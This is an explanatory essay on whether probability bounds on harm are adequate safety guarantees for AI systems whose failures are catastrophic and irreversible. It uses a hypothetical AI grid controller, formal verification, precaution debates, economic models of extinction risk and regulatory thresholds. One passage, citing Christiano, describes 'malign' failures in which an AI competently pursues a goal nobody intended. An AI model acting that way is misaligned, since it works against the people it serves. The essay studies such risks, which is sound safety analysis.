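# Whether bounded-probability safety guarantees are adequate against catastrophic AI failures

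## What a bounded-probability guarantee says and how it differs from a worst-case one

A bounded-probability guarantee is a claim that the probability of a system causing a specified harm is no higher than a stated number, over a stated period and under stated assumptions. A worst-case guarantee is a claim that the harm will not happen in any case the assumptions allow. Societies already judge much of their engineering by probabilities. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues recall in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They want developers of powerful AI systems to supply quantitative guarantees too, and would accept either a formal proof of safety or a sound upper limit on the probability of harm.

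It is harder to say whether the upper limit is good enough when the harm is catastrophic, meaning very large in scale, and irreversible, meaning that nobody can restore the earlier state, correct the mistake and try again the way bridge builders did after collapses.

### Five claims about a grid controller

A hypothetical AI system runs a national power grid. It reads the load on every line, opens and closes breakers, and sets the output of the power stations. The failure that matters is a nationwide blackout that lasts for weeks and kills many people. Those deaths make the harm irreversible, even though power eventually returns. A regulator has certified that the system will cause such a blackout with probability at most one in a million per year.

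H denotes the blackout, and a run is one complete history of the grid over the year, including all its storms, faults and switching operations. The regulator could have certified any of five claims.

| Claim | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case guarantee | no run contains H | Nothing that the assumptions allow leads to a blackout, however unlikely it is |
| Zero probability | Pr(H) = 0 | Runs with a blackout may exist, but together they have no probability |
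| Bounded-probability guarantee | Pr(H) ≤ p | The chance of a blackout is at most p |
| Robust bound | Pr(H under M) ≤ p for every M in a stated set | The chance is at most p whichever model of the grid, or whichever attacker, in the set is the real one |
| Bound with confidence 1 − δ | Pr[Pr(H) ≤ p] ≥ 1 − δ | A test produced the number p, and tests of this kind yield a true bound at least a fraction 1 − δ of the time |

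*Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) defines the first two claims for Markov decision processes, step-by-step models in which a controller picks actions and chance settles what follows. For the first claim, the analyst ignores the probabilities and treats the surroundings as an opponent free to pick any outcome in the model. For the second, the analyst keeps the probabilities, and the runs without harm must have a total probability of 1. The first claim implies the second, as *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) records, but the reverse can fail. For example, if a breaker sticks half the time and the controller keeps trying, it will eventually open with probability 1, although it could still stick every time.

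For a harm like the blackout, that gap mostly closes. A blackout, if it comes, comes after finitely many steps, and the probability of a finite run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, a standard fact that Katoen, Song and Zhang (2014), in *Probably Safe or Live*, build on. A product of finitely many positive numbers is positive. So in a model with separate, countable states, a blackout that can happen at all has some probability above zero. (Continuous quantities are an exception: a drifting voltage can hit one exact value with probability zero and still hit it.)

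*Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for finite games in which a team of controllers faces a hostile environment and cannot coordinate its random choices, like sensors after a network has split. If the team can make the probability of ever leaving the safe states as small as it likes, then some strategy makes it exactly zero. So if no strategy achieves zero, the risk has a positive lower bound, and getting below it requires changing the system being controlled, not just the controllers' strategy. The same is not true when the goal is to reach a state rather than stay within safe ones. Two robots trying to slip past a guard at a narrow door can bring their probability of success as close to 1 as they like without ever reaching 1.

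The third claim, "at most q", is the one on the regulator's certificate. Katoen and colleagues show that whenever it is false, a critic can refute it by exhibiting finite runs of the model whose probabilities add up to more than q. A false claim of "less than q" can't always be refuted this way, because a risk of exactly q may build up over an endless future while the risk over every finite stretch stays below q.

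All of this assumes the probabilities are known. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call that requirement often prohibitive in practice, because estimates from data carry statistical error. They replace the known probabilities with a set of possible ones and let an adversary, conventionally called "nature", choose from the set. This yields the fourth claim. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, give a small example. One outcome has a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and the only other outcome has a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The two must add up to 1, so the lowest probability nature can choose for the first outcome is 0.6, and a guarantee of reaching that outcome must be based on this figure.

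The rules for how nature chooses from the set matter as much as the set itself. If nature chooses once, at the start, the model describes a power transformer with a fixed but unknown failure rate. If nature chooses again at every step, the rate may rise just when a failure would do the most harm. Badings and colleagues also point out that the usual methods assume the same events are possible under every choice in the set. A robust bound from these methods therefore covers uncertainty about how often a relay sticks, but not a path to the blackout that was left out of the model.

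Testing supports the fifth kind of claim. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without needing intervention, from which one may conclude that it "probably" fails less than once in a million miles. But a car whose true rate is exactly one failure in a million miles has a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure, so the test supports this conclusion with only 63% confidence.

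*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical statistical interval to make the confidence explicit. If a language model gives n answers and none is harmful, the upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), at confidence 1 − α. A thousand harmless answers therefore give a bound of 0.53% at 99% confidence and 0.37% at 95%. Because the bound depends on the confidence level, a reported p is incomplete without its δ. *C-SafeGen* (2026), a method for filtering what language models write, also certifies a bound on risk at a stated confidence. That confidence usually depends on the samples being independent draws from one unchanging source. Badings and colleagues warn that hardware failures and wear can change the source.

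### Four things to fill in

These claims mean little until somebody specifies the harm event, the period, the assumptions and the source of the probability. (A pure worst-case guarantee does not need the last.) Nazeri and colleagues specify all four, using a limit on the answer's length in place of a period. They count as harmful whatever an "oracle" labels harmful, and the oracle may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. They assume a fixed model and a single fixed prompt. The probability comes from the model's random choice of each next word.

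*Lumos* (2025) also certifies language models, but it measures probability over prompts drawn at random from a distribution, whereas Nazeri and colleagues fix a single prompt. One of the sample specifications in *Lumos* requires a safe response with probability at least 0.99 over prompts designed to elicit harm. Both methods produce a number that could be called "the probability of a harmful answer", but the two numbers are not comparable, because a model might be perfectly safe on the one fixed prompt and very unsafe on the rest.

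The period is the easiest of the four to lose. If each unit carries an independent risk of one in a million, the chance of at least one blackout in n units is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

Over one year this comes to one in a million if the unit is a year (n = 1), about 0.9% if it is an hour (n = 8,760), and near certainty if it is an action and the controller acts every second (n ≈ 31.5 million). The risk also grows with the number of controllers. If 200 countries each install one that just meets the yearly bound, and the grids fail independently, the chance of a blackout somewhere is one in 5,000 per year and about 1% over fifty years. Some recent work therefore includes the unit in the claim. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts for AI agents that specify a probability, a confidence and the number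 of steps over which the contract holds.

### Randomness and ignorance

A deeper difficulty is that the probability can come from different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world. Badings and colleagues illustrate it with a car that reaches a slightly different speed each time it receives the same push. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more information would reduce, such as not knowing the car's mass because the engineers have not weighed it. Many cases mix the two, like the toss of a coin whose bias nobody knows. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) adds that whether an uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the modelling context.

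The same probability can reflect either chance events or uncertainty about the system itself. Suppose two countries each have a certificate that puts the chance of a grid blackout in the coming year at one in a million. In the first, engineers fully understand the grid's controller, and a blackout requires a coincidence of lightning strikes that occurs in one year out of a million. In the second, the weather poses no threat, but the engineers can't rule out a software flaw that would certainly bring down the grid within the first year. They put the chance that the flaw exists at one in a million.

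The two certificates give the same risk for the first year but different risks over longer periods. Over fifty years the lightning risk grows to one in 20,000, while the software risk stays at one in a million, because a flaw of that kind would already have caused a failure in the first year. If each controller is copied to 200 countries, lightning has a one in 5,000 chance per year of blacking out at least one grid and almost no chance of blacking out all of them, assuming the weather in each country is independent. The flaw has a one in a million chance of blacking out all 200 in the same year. The expected number of blackouts in the first year is the same in both cases. For an irreversible harm, the second pattern is arguably much worse, because no unaffected neighbour is left to send help.

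Inspecting the code might settle the software question, but no inspection would change the chance of lightning. The software figure is also a judgement, so a second team could put it at one in a thousand without contradicting any record of blackouts.

Sometimes even a judgement of that kind has no basis. Badings and colleagues see no logical justification for reasoning about the probability that the car behaves in a certain way if all we know is that its mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kg. Uncertainty for which no single probability can be justified is called Knightian uncertainty. A robust bound is one way to handle it, because the bound must hold for every mass in the range and doesn't require assumptions about which masses are likely.

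### Worst-case guarantees are conditional too

A worst-case guarantee also has limits, though it is appealing because it doesn't include a probability of failure. An argument about self-driving cars shows how easily people lose sight of those limits. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed minimal safety requirements for every self-driving car and a way to verify them. A LessWrong post, *proveably safe self driving cars*, presented the result as proof that, if everyone on the road followed the rules, these cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong.

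A commenter objected that the road might be more slippery than the system estimates, that the software might misread the road layout, and that real pedestrians do not follow the model's rules. The post's author replied that the claim was about accidents the car causes, and changed "have" to "cause". The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich wrote that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would need a perfect account of what the system does not know. The author accepted this as a general claim but defended the narrower one, and adopted a new title suggested in the comments, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*.

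The critics did not dispute the mathematics, but they doubted that the cases in the model were the ones cars will meet. The same doubt applies to even the strongest possible proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a verifier that establishes a failure probability of zero, but only "relative to the world model", the mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Bensalem and colleagues limit their guarantees for AI agents to a certified range of operating conditions. The guarantees lapse outside that range, even if the machine is physically able to operate there.

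Suppose the grid controller came with a worst-case certificate: no blackout, provided that no more than two major lines fail in the same hour. Within that condition the promise is absolute. It holds for the unluckiest pair of lines and for a saboteur who picks the pair. About a third line it is silent. If storms take out three lines at once in one year out of 10,000, and nothing else can break the condition, then all that follows from the certificate is

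Pr(H) ≤ Pr(the condition fails) = 1 in 10,000 per year

which is a hundred times weaker than the one-in-a-million certificate, if that one took such storms into account. A worst-case guarantee over a narrow set of cases can protect people less than a probability bound over a wide one.

When its assumptions hold, a worst-case guarantee rules out the harm, while a bounded-probability guarantee still allows it occasionally, even if every component works as described. Designers can also combine the two. Gaba studies controllers that must meet one threshold in every run and a higher one with probability 1, or as close to 1 as required. A grid operator might similarly want a worst-case guarantee against a national blackout and a probability bound on local power cuts. Both kinds of guarantee are conditional, so their assumptions need as much scrutiny as the guarantees themselves.

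To decide whether the one-in-a-million certificate is adequate, the regulator has to answer three questions. Is it ever acceptable to take a risk of this kind, when the harm is irreversible? If so, is one in a million per year low enough? And does the bound hold for the actual grid?

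## Whether any nonzero probability of irreversible harm can be accepted

Some harms leave nobody able to correct the mistake, whereas engineers can learn from a collapsed bridge and build the next one differently. A regulator who waits for proof that the risk of such a harm was too high will get that proof too late to act on it. Most arguments for refusing a certificate that puts the risk at no more than one in a million start from this problem.

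### No second try

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) use "ruin" only for irrecoverable losses, such as a gambler losing his whole fortune or a species dying out. Risk managers ordinarily estimate future failures by counting past ones, but with ruin the count stays at zero until it is too late. The paper cites the financial crash of 2008 as a warning, because data going back to the 1980s had looked so stable that the period was called "the great moderation".

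Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument about machine learning in 2018. Developers usually judge a system by its average performance on cases like those it was trained on. A failure that happens once in a million cases hardly changes that average, and the average doesn't show how the system will perform in unfamiliar conditions. A powerful system that rarely fails might still quickly do irreversible damage, so Christiano wants assurance that even its failures will never be too bad.

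This demand applies only to some failures. Christiano separates "benign" failures, in which a system handles a new situation badly, from "malign" ones, in which it competently pursues a goal nobody intended. A grid controller that mishandles a rare ice storm fails benignly in this sense, even if thousands die. Christiano thinks eliminating benign failures in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible. He hopes developers can eliminate malign ones, but he considers the difficulty of doing so one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI might prove impossible.

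In an earlier piece from 2016, he defined a catastrophe as something people are unwilling to let happen even once. But he would count a run as catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision in circumstances it should have been able to handle. Without that requirement, no controller could meet the standard, since hostile enough conditions can black out any grid. A regulator could use this definition and tolerate no catastrophic decisions, but would still need a probability for catastrophic outcomes.

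### Ruin under repeated exposure

If every exposure carries the same small, independent risk of ruin, enough exposures make ruin almost certain. At a risk of one in 10,000 per exposure, a figure Taleb and colleagues use, the chance of ruin is 63% over 10,000 exposures and 99% over 50,000. They add that no risk of this kind is a one-off, because the reasoning that justified the first exposure will also justify the next. Society should therefore treat any real risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

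The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't specify how long "eventually" is. At a risk of one in a million per year, the grid reaches even odds of a blackout after about 693,000 years. The certainty of a blackout also assumes a constant yearly risk. If engineers could halve that risk every year, the total probability of a blackout over all future years would never exceed two in a million. Repeated exposure is therefore at least as good a reason to keep reducing the risk as to prohibit it.

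Taleb and colleagues have a second argument, which does not depend on the risk being taken repeatedly. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so the harm is infinite. Multiplying it by any nonzero probability still gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

If ruin counts as an infinite loss and every available option carries some chance of it, every option has an infinite expected loss, and the regulator has no reason to prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin to a one-in-two chance. Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem by treating some risks as practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years. This argument relies on a very long record without ruin, but elsewhere they refuse to accept clean records as evidence against ruin. Treating some risks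 as practically zero also sets a threshold for acceptable risk, though they don't give it a number.

This version of the precautionary principle applies only to harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone, with human extinction as the model case. It leaves local harms to cost-benefit analysis. A blackout in one country would be terrible, but it is probably a local harm. One flawed controller copied to 200 countries comes much closer to the kind of harm the principle covers.

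### The dismal theorem

Taleb and colleagues assume an infinite harm, but the economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar result by starting from uncertainty about how bad things could get. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) examines how much a society should give up today for one extra, certain unit of consumption in the future. The worse the future might be, the more that unit is worth. The argument for his "dismal theorem" has five steps.

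1. Set consumption today at 1 and future consumption at e^Y, where Y is growth and may be hugely negative after a disaster. An extra unit matters more to a poorer society. Under a standard utility function its value is proportional to e^(−γY), where γ measures aversion to risk, so what the society should pay depends on the average of e^(−γY).
2. If Y follows a bell curve whose spread is known, that average is finite. Terrible outcomes count for exponentially more, but their probability falls faster still.
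3. Nobody knows the spread. Analysts must estimate it from a limited number of observations and average over the uncertainty that remains. With a conventional starting assumption, the bell curve turns into a Student-t curve. It looks almost the same in the middle, but its tail thins out only as a power of the distance from the centre, which makes it a "fat" tail.
4. An exponential outgrows any power, so the average becomes infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough.
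5. To get a usable answer, Weitzman puts a floor under consumption. He ties the floor to a parameter λ, the rate at which a society would trade consumption against the risk of its own destruction. As λ rises, the amount worth paying rises without limit, however much data there is.

With γ = 2, Weitzman's utility function implies that a society should pay a share pλ/(1 + pλ) of its consumption to remove a probability p of its own end. In his example, λ is 1,000 and p is half a percent, so the share is 83%. For a one-in-a-million risk, the share is 0.1% if λ is 1,000 and 50% if λ is a million. Studies of what people pay to avoid dying suggest a λ of about 100 for a single life, but for civilisation Weitzman offers only "some very big number". The formula therefore allows some nonzero risk to be accepted, but the right level of precaution depends on a value of λ that nobody knows how to measure.

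The theorem also reveals a weakness in the regulator's certificate, which limits the probability of the blackout but not its severity. Suppose that each doubling of the death toll only halves its probability. Each doubling then adds the same amount to the expected number of deaths, which stops growing only when the toll reaches the entire population. A national grid at least has such a limit, and Weitzman accepts prior knowledge that limits the total damage as the only legitimate way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. For harms to civilisation as a whole, the limit may be too high to help much.

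The economist William Nordhaus argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which fail in a wide range of uncertain situations. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives a simplified version of the analysis. If the probability density of consumption c behaves like cᵏ near zero, and γ measures risk aversion, expected utility is finite exactly when k + 2 is greater than γ. It is finite with k = 1.5 and γ = 2.5, but not with k = 1 and γ = 3.5. Fat tails therefore prevent expected utility from being finite only if they are very fat or risk aversion is very strong.

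In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) finds that most objections to the theorem can be met by modifying it. Some critics argued that an infinite price for the first unit of future consumption shows only that society should set aside some finite amount. Millner replies that this assumes a safe way to transfer consumption to the future, which climate policy does not offer. Other critics challenged the assumption of fat tails. Millner agrees that a different starting assumption would make the tails thin, but shows that a version of the theorem needs only a positive probability of zero consumption, provided γ is at least 1 near that point.

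He thinks the criticism of the utility function, which falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, does succeed. If the loss from the worst outcome is extremely large but bounded, the expected loss is finite. Society then has to decide how bad a catastrophe is, because this can't be derived from a theorem about probability.

### Refusing also carries a risk

A regulator who rejects the certificate still needs someone to run the grid. If the current human operators cause a national blackout once in 10,000 years, keeping them means accepting a hundred times the certified risk. Sunstein (2003) generalizes this objection to strong precautionary principles in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. In the cases that matter, every option, including inaction, creates some risk, so a strong precautionary principle forbids them all and "leads in no direction at all".

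Defenders of precaution have responded by narrowing it. One candidate for a precautionary rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, maximin gives absurd results. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields 7 or 6 and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is higher, even if the better outcome of each option has a 99% chance, making the expected values 6.99 and 14.9.

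According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that maximin is reasonable when four conditions hold: the likelihoods are unknown or very insecure, the decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, the options it rejects have unacceptable outcomes, and the outcomes under consideration are realistic. Gardiner gives buying insurance as an everyday example.

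If the regulator has good reason to believe the certificate's bound, the likelihood of a blackout is not insecure in Gardiner's sense, so the first condition fails and maximin does not apply. It may still apply if the bound rests on guesswork. The second condition is doubtful too, because a better controller might prevent local power cuts that kill people, and few regulators could be indifferent to that.

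*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. Ambiguity aversion is pessimism in the absence of precise probabilities, so a trustworthy bound largely removes its basis. Risk avoidance gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are precise, so a risk-avoiding regulator could believe the one-in-a-million figure and still refuse to accept the risk. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's project. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions about precaution better than his principle does, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong.

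*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes that when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should, as a precaution, buy an "option" to prevent it later. For a power grid run by an AI controller, this could mean keeping the old control room staffed. The option is worth most when regulators can learn about the risk by waiting, as they might with a software flaw but not with lightning. It is worth little if the controller can bring down the grid before the staff can react.

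Weitzman adds that in climate policy both action and inaction can be irreversible, because a society cannot easily recover a huge investment in clean technology or remove greenhouse gases.

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) sets out a separate principle for catastrophic harm, which calls for special precautions against worst-case scenarios. The principle rests partly on the claims that people sometimes do not appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses and that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and pay off in the distant future. It also rests on the distinction between ordinary risk and Knightian uncertainty. For a regulator who already calculates expected losses properly and acts on them promptly, the principle adds something only where the probabilities themselves are in doubt.

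### Three rules for one grid

These disagreements affect which design a regulator would choose. Suppose that a national blackout would kill 100,000 people and that three designs are available. A fast controller minimizes local power cuts. The certified controller avoids some risky switching operations but causes more local cuts. The third design divides the grid into regional islands that cannot bring one another down, so no national blackout occurs in any run of the model.

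| Design | Chance of national blackout per year | Average deaths per year from lesser power cuts | Total expected deaths per year | Deaths in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast controller | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 11 | 100,000 |
| Certified controller | 1 in a million | 20 | 20.1 | 100,000 |
| Regional islands | 0 | 60 | 60 | 5,000 |

A regulator who minimises expected deaths chooses the fast controller. A regulator who caps the chance of a national blackout at one in a million, and then minimises expected deaths among the designs that pass, chooses the certified controller. A regulator who follows maximin, which selects the option with the least bad worst case, chooses the islands.

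Maximin favors the islands here, although they lead to 2,450 more expected deaths over fifty years than the fast controller, because they remove a one in 2,000 chance of the blackout in that time. The rule is also sensitive to extremely unlikely events. If somebody discovers a one in a trillion chance that a solar storm could take down every island at once, the worst cases of all three designs are equally bad and maximin no longer favors the islands.

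The cap has a different weakness, which is that it gives the same answer whether the blackout would kill a thousand people or ten million. A regulator who minimises expected deaths would switch to the certified controller if the toll were above about 1.1 million, and to the islands if it were above 40 million. For a large enough catastrophe, minimising expected deaths is therefore as cautious as maximin. How to set the cap is a separate problem, but some of its appeal is that the regulator can apply it without anyone having to agree on exactly how bad a blackout would be.

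### Jones's cut-off risks

In the grid example, lives are at stake on both sides. But decisions about advanced AI often weigh a risk to everyone's life against prosperity, and whether the risk is acceptable then depends on how much extra consumption is worth to people who are already fairly rich. Jones (2023) built two simple economic models of that choice in *The A.I. Dilemma*.

In the first, society runs a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction, though Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up". It is best to continue until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the ratio of growth to risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life starts out worth roughly 6 years of consumption.

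How quickly that value climbs from 6 to 10 depends on γ, the same measure of risk aversion as in Weitzman's model. With γ = 1, known as log utility, it rises so slowly that society runs the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the chance of extinction is one in three. With γ = 2, additional consumption loses its value much faster, so society stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is below 6, so society should never start under either value of γ.

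The second model treats extinction as a one-time risk taken when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. With it, consumption grows at 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, an extreme case Jones calls a singularity. In some versions the AI also halves mortality, so that people live to 200 on average. The cut-off is the extinction risk at which adopting and refusing are equally good.

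| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

For a singularity without longer lives, the formula for the cut-off is short:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g/r)

Here v is the current value of a year of life (6), g is ordinary growth (2%) and r is the effective discount rate, which combines impatience, births and deaths (2%). With γ = 2 this gives 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%. Even infinite consumption justifies so little risk because utility has an upper limit whenever γ is above 1, and people in rich countries are already a good part of the way to that limit. The benefit of longer lives is not limited in this way and, as Jones puts it, comes "in the same units" as extinction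 risk, which is why halving mortality raises the cut-offs so much.

Caring more about the future can lower or raise the cut-off. As the discount rate r falls towards zero, the cut-off for a singularity also falls to zero, because there is an unlimited future to lose. But if the AI also halves mortality, a low discount rate raises the cut-off above 90%, because all those future people would live longer too.

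All these cut-offs are break-even points, and a society that can cheaply reduce a risk has no reason to accept the highest one it could justify. The one-in-a-million risk on the grid certificate is thousands of times lower than the cut-offs, but it may be less cautious than that gap suggests. Jones leaves out spending on safety and notes that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered. His model also treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, which is a large omission in a debate about irreversible harm. Many people feel that the second is worse because nobody is left to rebuild, and Jones accepts that this could justify lower cut-offs.

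### Whose risk tolerance counts

A single value of γ represents everyone's attitude to risk, although people differ. In Jones's models, the poor have more to gain from growth, so they should be more willing than the rich to gamble. Jones also told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems may tolerate more risk than the average person. If these entrepreneurs decide how much risk to take, other people bear a risk they would have turned down.

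One objection is to accepting a small probability of irreversible harm on someone else's behalf. Taleb and colleagues regard a man who bets his own farm as mostly exercising a personal preference, but policymakers are betting with what belongs to everyone. The people who depend on the grid never agreed to the risk the certificate allows, and children and future generations could not have agreed to it.

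If the demand for consent means a veto, though, it runs into Sunstein's problem, because one resident could block the controller and another could block the human operators. It is more persuasive as a procedural claim that the people exposed to the risk should have a say in the number and a share in the benefits. Adding up their preferences would not settle the matter either. Millner shows that even if every individual regards catastrophe as only finitely bad, a standard way of combining their preferences can make it infinitely bad for society. A vanishingly small group of extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total.

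### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Expected value is also problematic because it multiplies probability by stakes, and the stakes can grow as fast as the probability shrinks, or faster. In the classic example, the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. Each further toss is half as likely to be needed, so every possible ending adds the same amount to the expected prize, and the sum is infinite. In a related problem called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a minute chance of honesty seems to make handing it over worthwhile.

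Nordhaus uses this to criticize Weitzman's utility function. If utility falls to minus infinity at zero consumption, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid whether the chance of impact is one in ten billion or 10 to the power of minus one million. Similar arithmetic leads to the opposite extreme in Jones's model. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and any risk of extinction short of certainty is worth taking for a singularity.

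Setting limits on utility solves both problems. Millner credits the mathematician Karl Menger with proving in 1934 that every unbounded utility function has its own version of the St. Petersburg paradox. But close to the lower limit, further harm hardly counts, so a regulator might see little difference between losing most of humanity and losing all of it. The answer also depends on where the limit is set, so the regulator again needs something like Weitzman's λ.

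Treating very small probabilities as zero requires a cut-off, which Weitzman calls arbitrary because whoever sets it casually decides which part of the bad tail to ignore. Whether a risk falls below the cut-off also depends on how the risk is divided. For example, a risk of one in a million per year is about one in nine billion per hour. If a regulator ignores anything below one in a billion, every hour of operation counts as risk-free, which implies that the whole year is risk-free too, even though the yearly risk is above the cut-off. Rounding a probability down to zero also makes the size of the harm irrelevant.

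A more defensible method is to keep very unlikely events in the analysis and check whether they change the decision. Nordhaus describes planners deciding how far from a fault line people must build. They start with earthquakes that have at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then add those with a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%, and so on. If the safe distance levels off, they can stop. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, the policy depends on the rarest events and no best distance exists.

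The regulator can run the same test on the grid. Suppose the blackout kills at least 100,000 people, each doubling of the toll halves its probability, and the country has 50 million inhabitants. Counting every toll up to the whole population raises the fast controller's expected deaths from 11 a year to about 17, and the certified controller's from 20.1 to 20.7. The islands stay at 60. The three options still rank in the same order, so a regulator who goes by expected deaths can leave the rarest blackouts out of the decision while accepting that they are possible.

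## How an acceptable probability is chosen

A regulator who tolerates some risk of a national blackout still has to decide how much. Although it looks calculated, a figure like the one in a million on the grid certificate is often a round number that one regulator picked and others copied.

Such a limit is usually called a risk threshold. It pairs a probability with a severity of harm, and nobody may build, deploy or run a system whose estimated risk exceeds it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) found no good general guidance on setting one, so they reviewed the thresholds used in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries.

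### Borrowed numbers

Some regulators start from risks that people already run, such as driving. Most, according to Koessler and colleagues, seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country. That may explain why so many of them set the same cap on any one person's risk of death, one in a million per year.

A cap on individual risk works badly for catastrophes because it doesn't account for how many people die together. Suppose again that the country has 50 million inhabitants and that a blackout kills 100,000 of them. If such a blackout happens once in a million years, the average inhabitant's yearly risk of dying in one is two in a billion, 500 times below the usual cap of one in a million. Even a one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction would just meet the cap, with an expected toll of 8,000 deaths a year.

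Many regulators limit societal risk, often with an F/N curve, which plots the allowed frequency of accidents (F) against the number of deaths (N). The slope of the curve is a value judgement. If accidents with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, accidents of every size are allowed to contribute equally to expected deaths. A steeper slope expresses a special aversion to large accidents. In the Dutch nuclear industry, for example, an accident with 10 deaths may have a yearly probability of at most 10⁻⁵, and one with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer.

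The table extends the Dutch rule, and a gentler one with the same starting point, far beyond the accidents that regulators had in mind.

| Deaths in one accident | Allowed per year, 10⁻⁵/N² | Allowed per year, 10⁻⁵/N |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in a billion |
| 8 billion | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

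The certified grid controller would exceed the gentler limit by a factor of 1,000 and the Dutch one by a factor of 10 million. In the last row, the Dutch rule allows one extinction in a period trillions of times longer than the age of the universe. No analysis could support such a figure, so at that scale the curve shows little more than that the acceptable probability should be very small.

Regulators disagree widely about the acceptable probability of even familiar kinds of accidents, so there is a precedent for almost any number within a wide range. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found acceptable yearly probabilities from one in a million, in a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, in a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels.

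### Costs, benefits and public views

Under British safety law, regulators set two risk thresholds instead of a single cap. An activity may not go ahead if its risk is above the upper threshold, and the operator need do nothing more if the risk is below the lower one. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For the annual risk that a nuclear plant kills a given member of the public, the thresholds are one in 10,000 and one in a million.

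Suppose a backup system would halve the grid controller's risk of a blackout. It would save an average of 0.05 lives a year, worth $500,000 if the regulator values a life at $10 million. The operator might have to spend several times that before the cost became grossly disproportionate. If the harm were extinction, halving the same probability would save an average of 4,000 lives a year, worth $40 billion, even without counting future generations. ALARP can therefore require large efforts to reduce a probability that already meets a fixed cap. Critics say the rule is vague and stifles innovation.

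Cost-benefit analysis can also produce the threshold itself, though few regulators have tried. Maritime regulators used company revenue to measure aviation's benefit per death, then applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not capture much of the value of a scientific advance. Jones's models do not rely on revenue, but his cut-offs for extinction risk vary enormously with the assumptions. An analyst also has to decide whether it is worse to block a safe system or to approve a dangerous one. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin of safety where the harm is more serious and irreversible.

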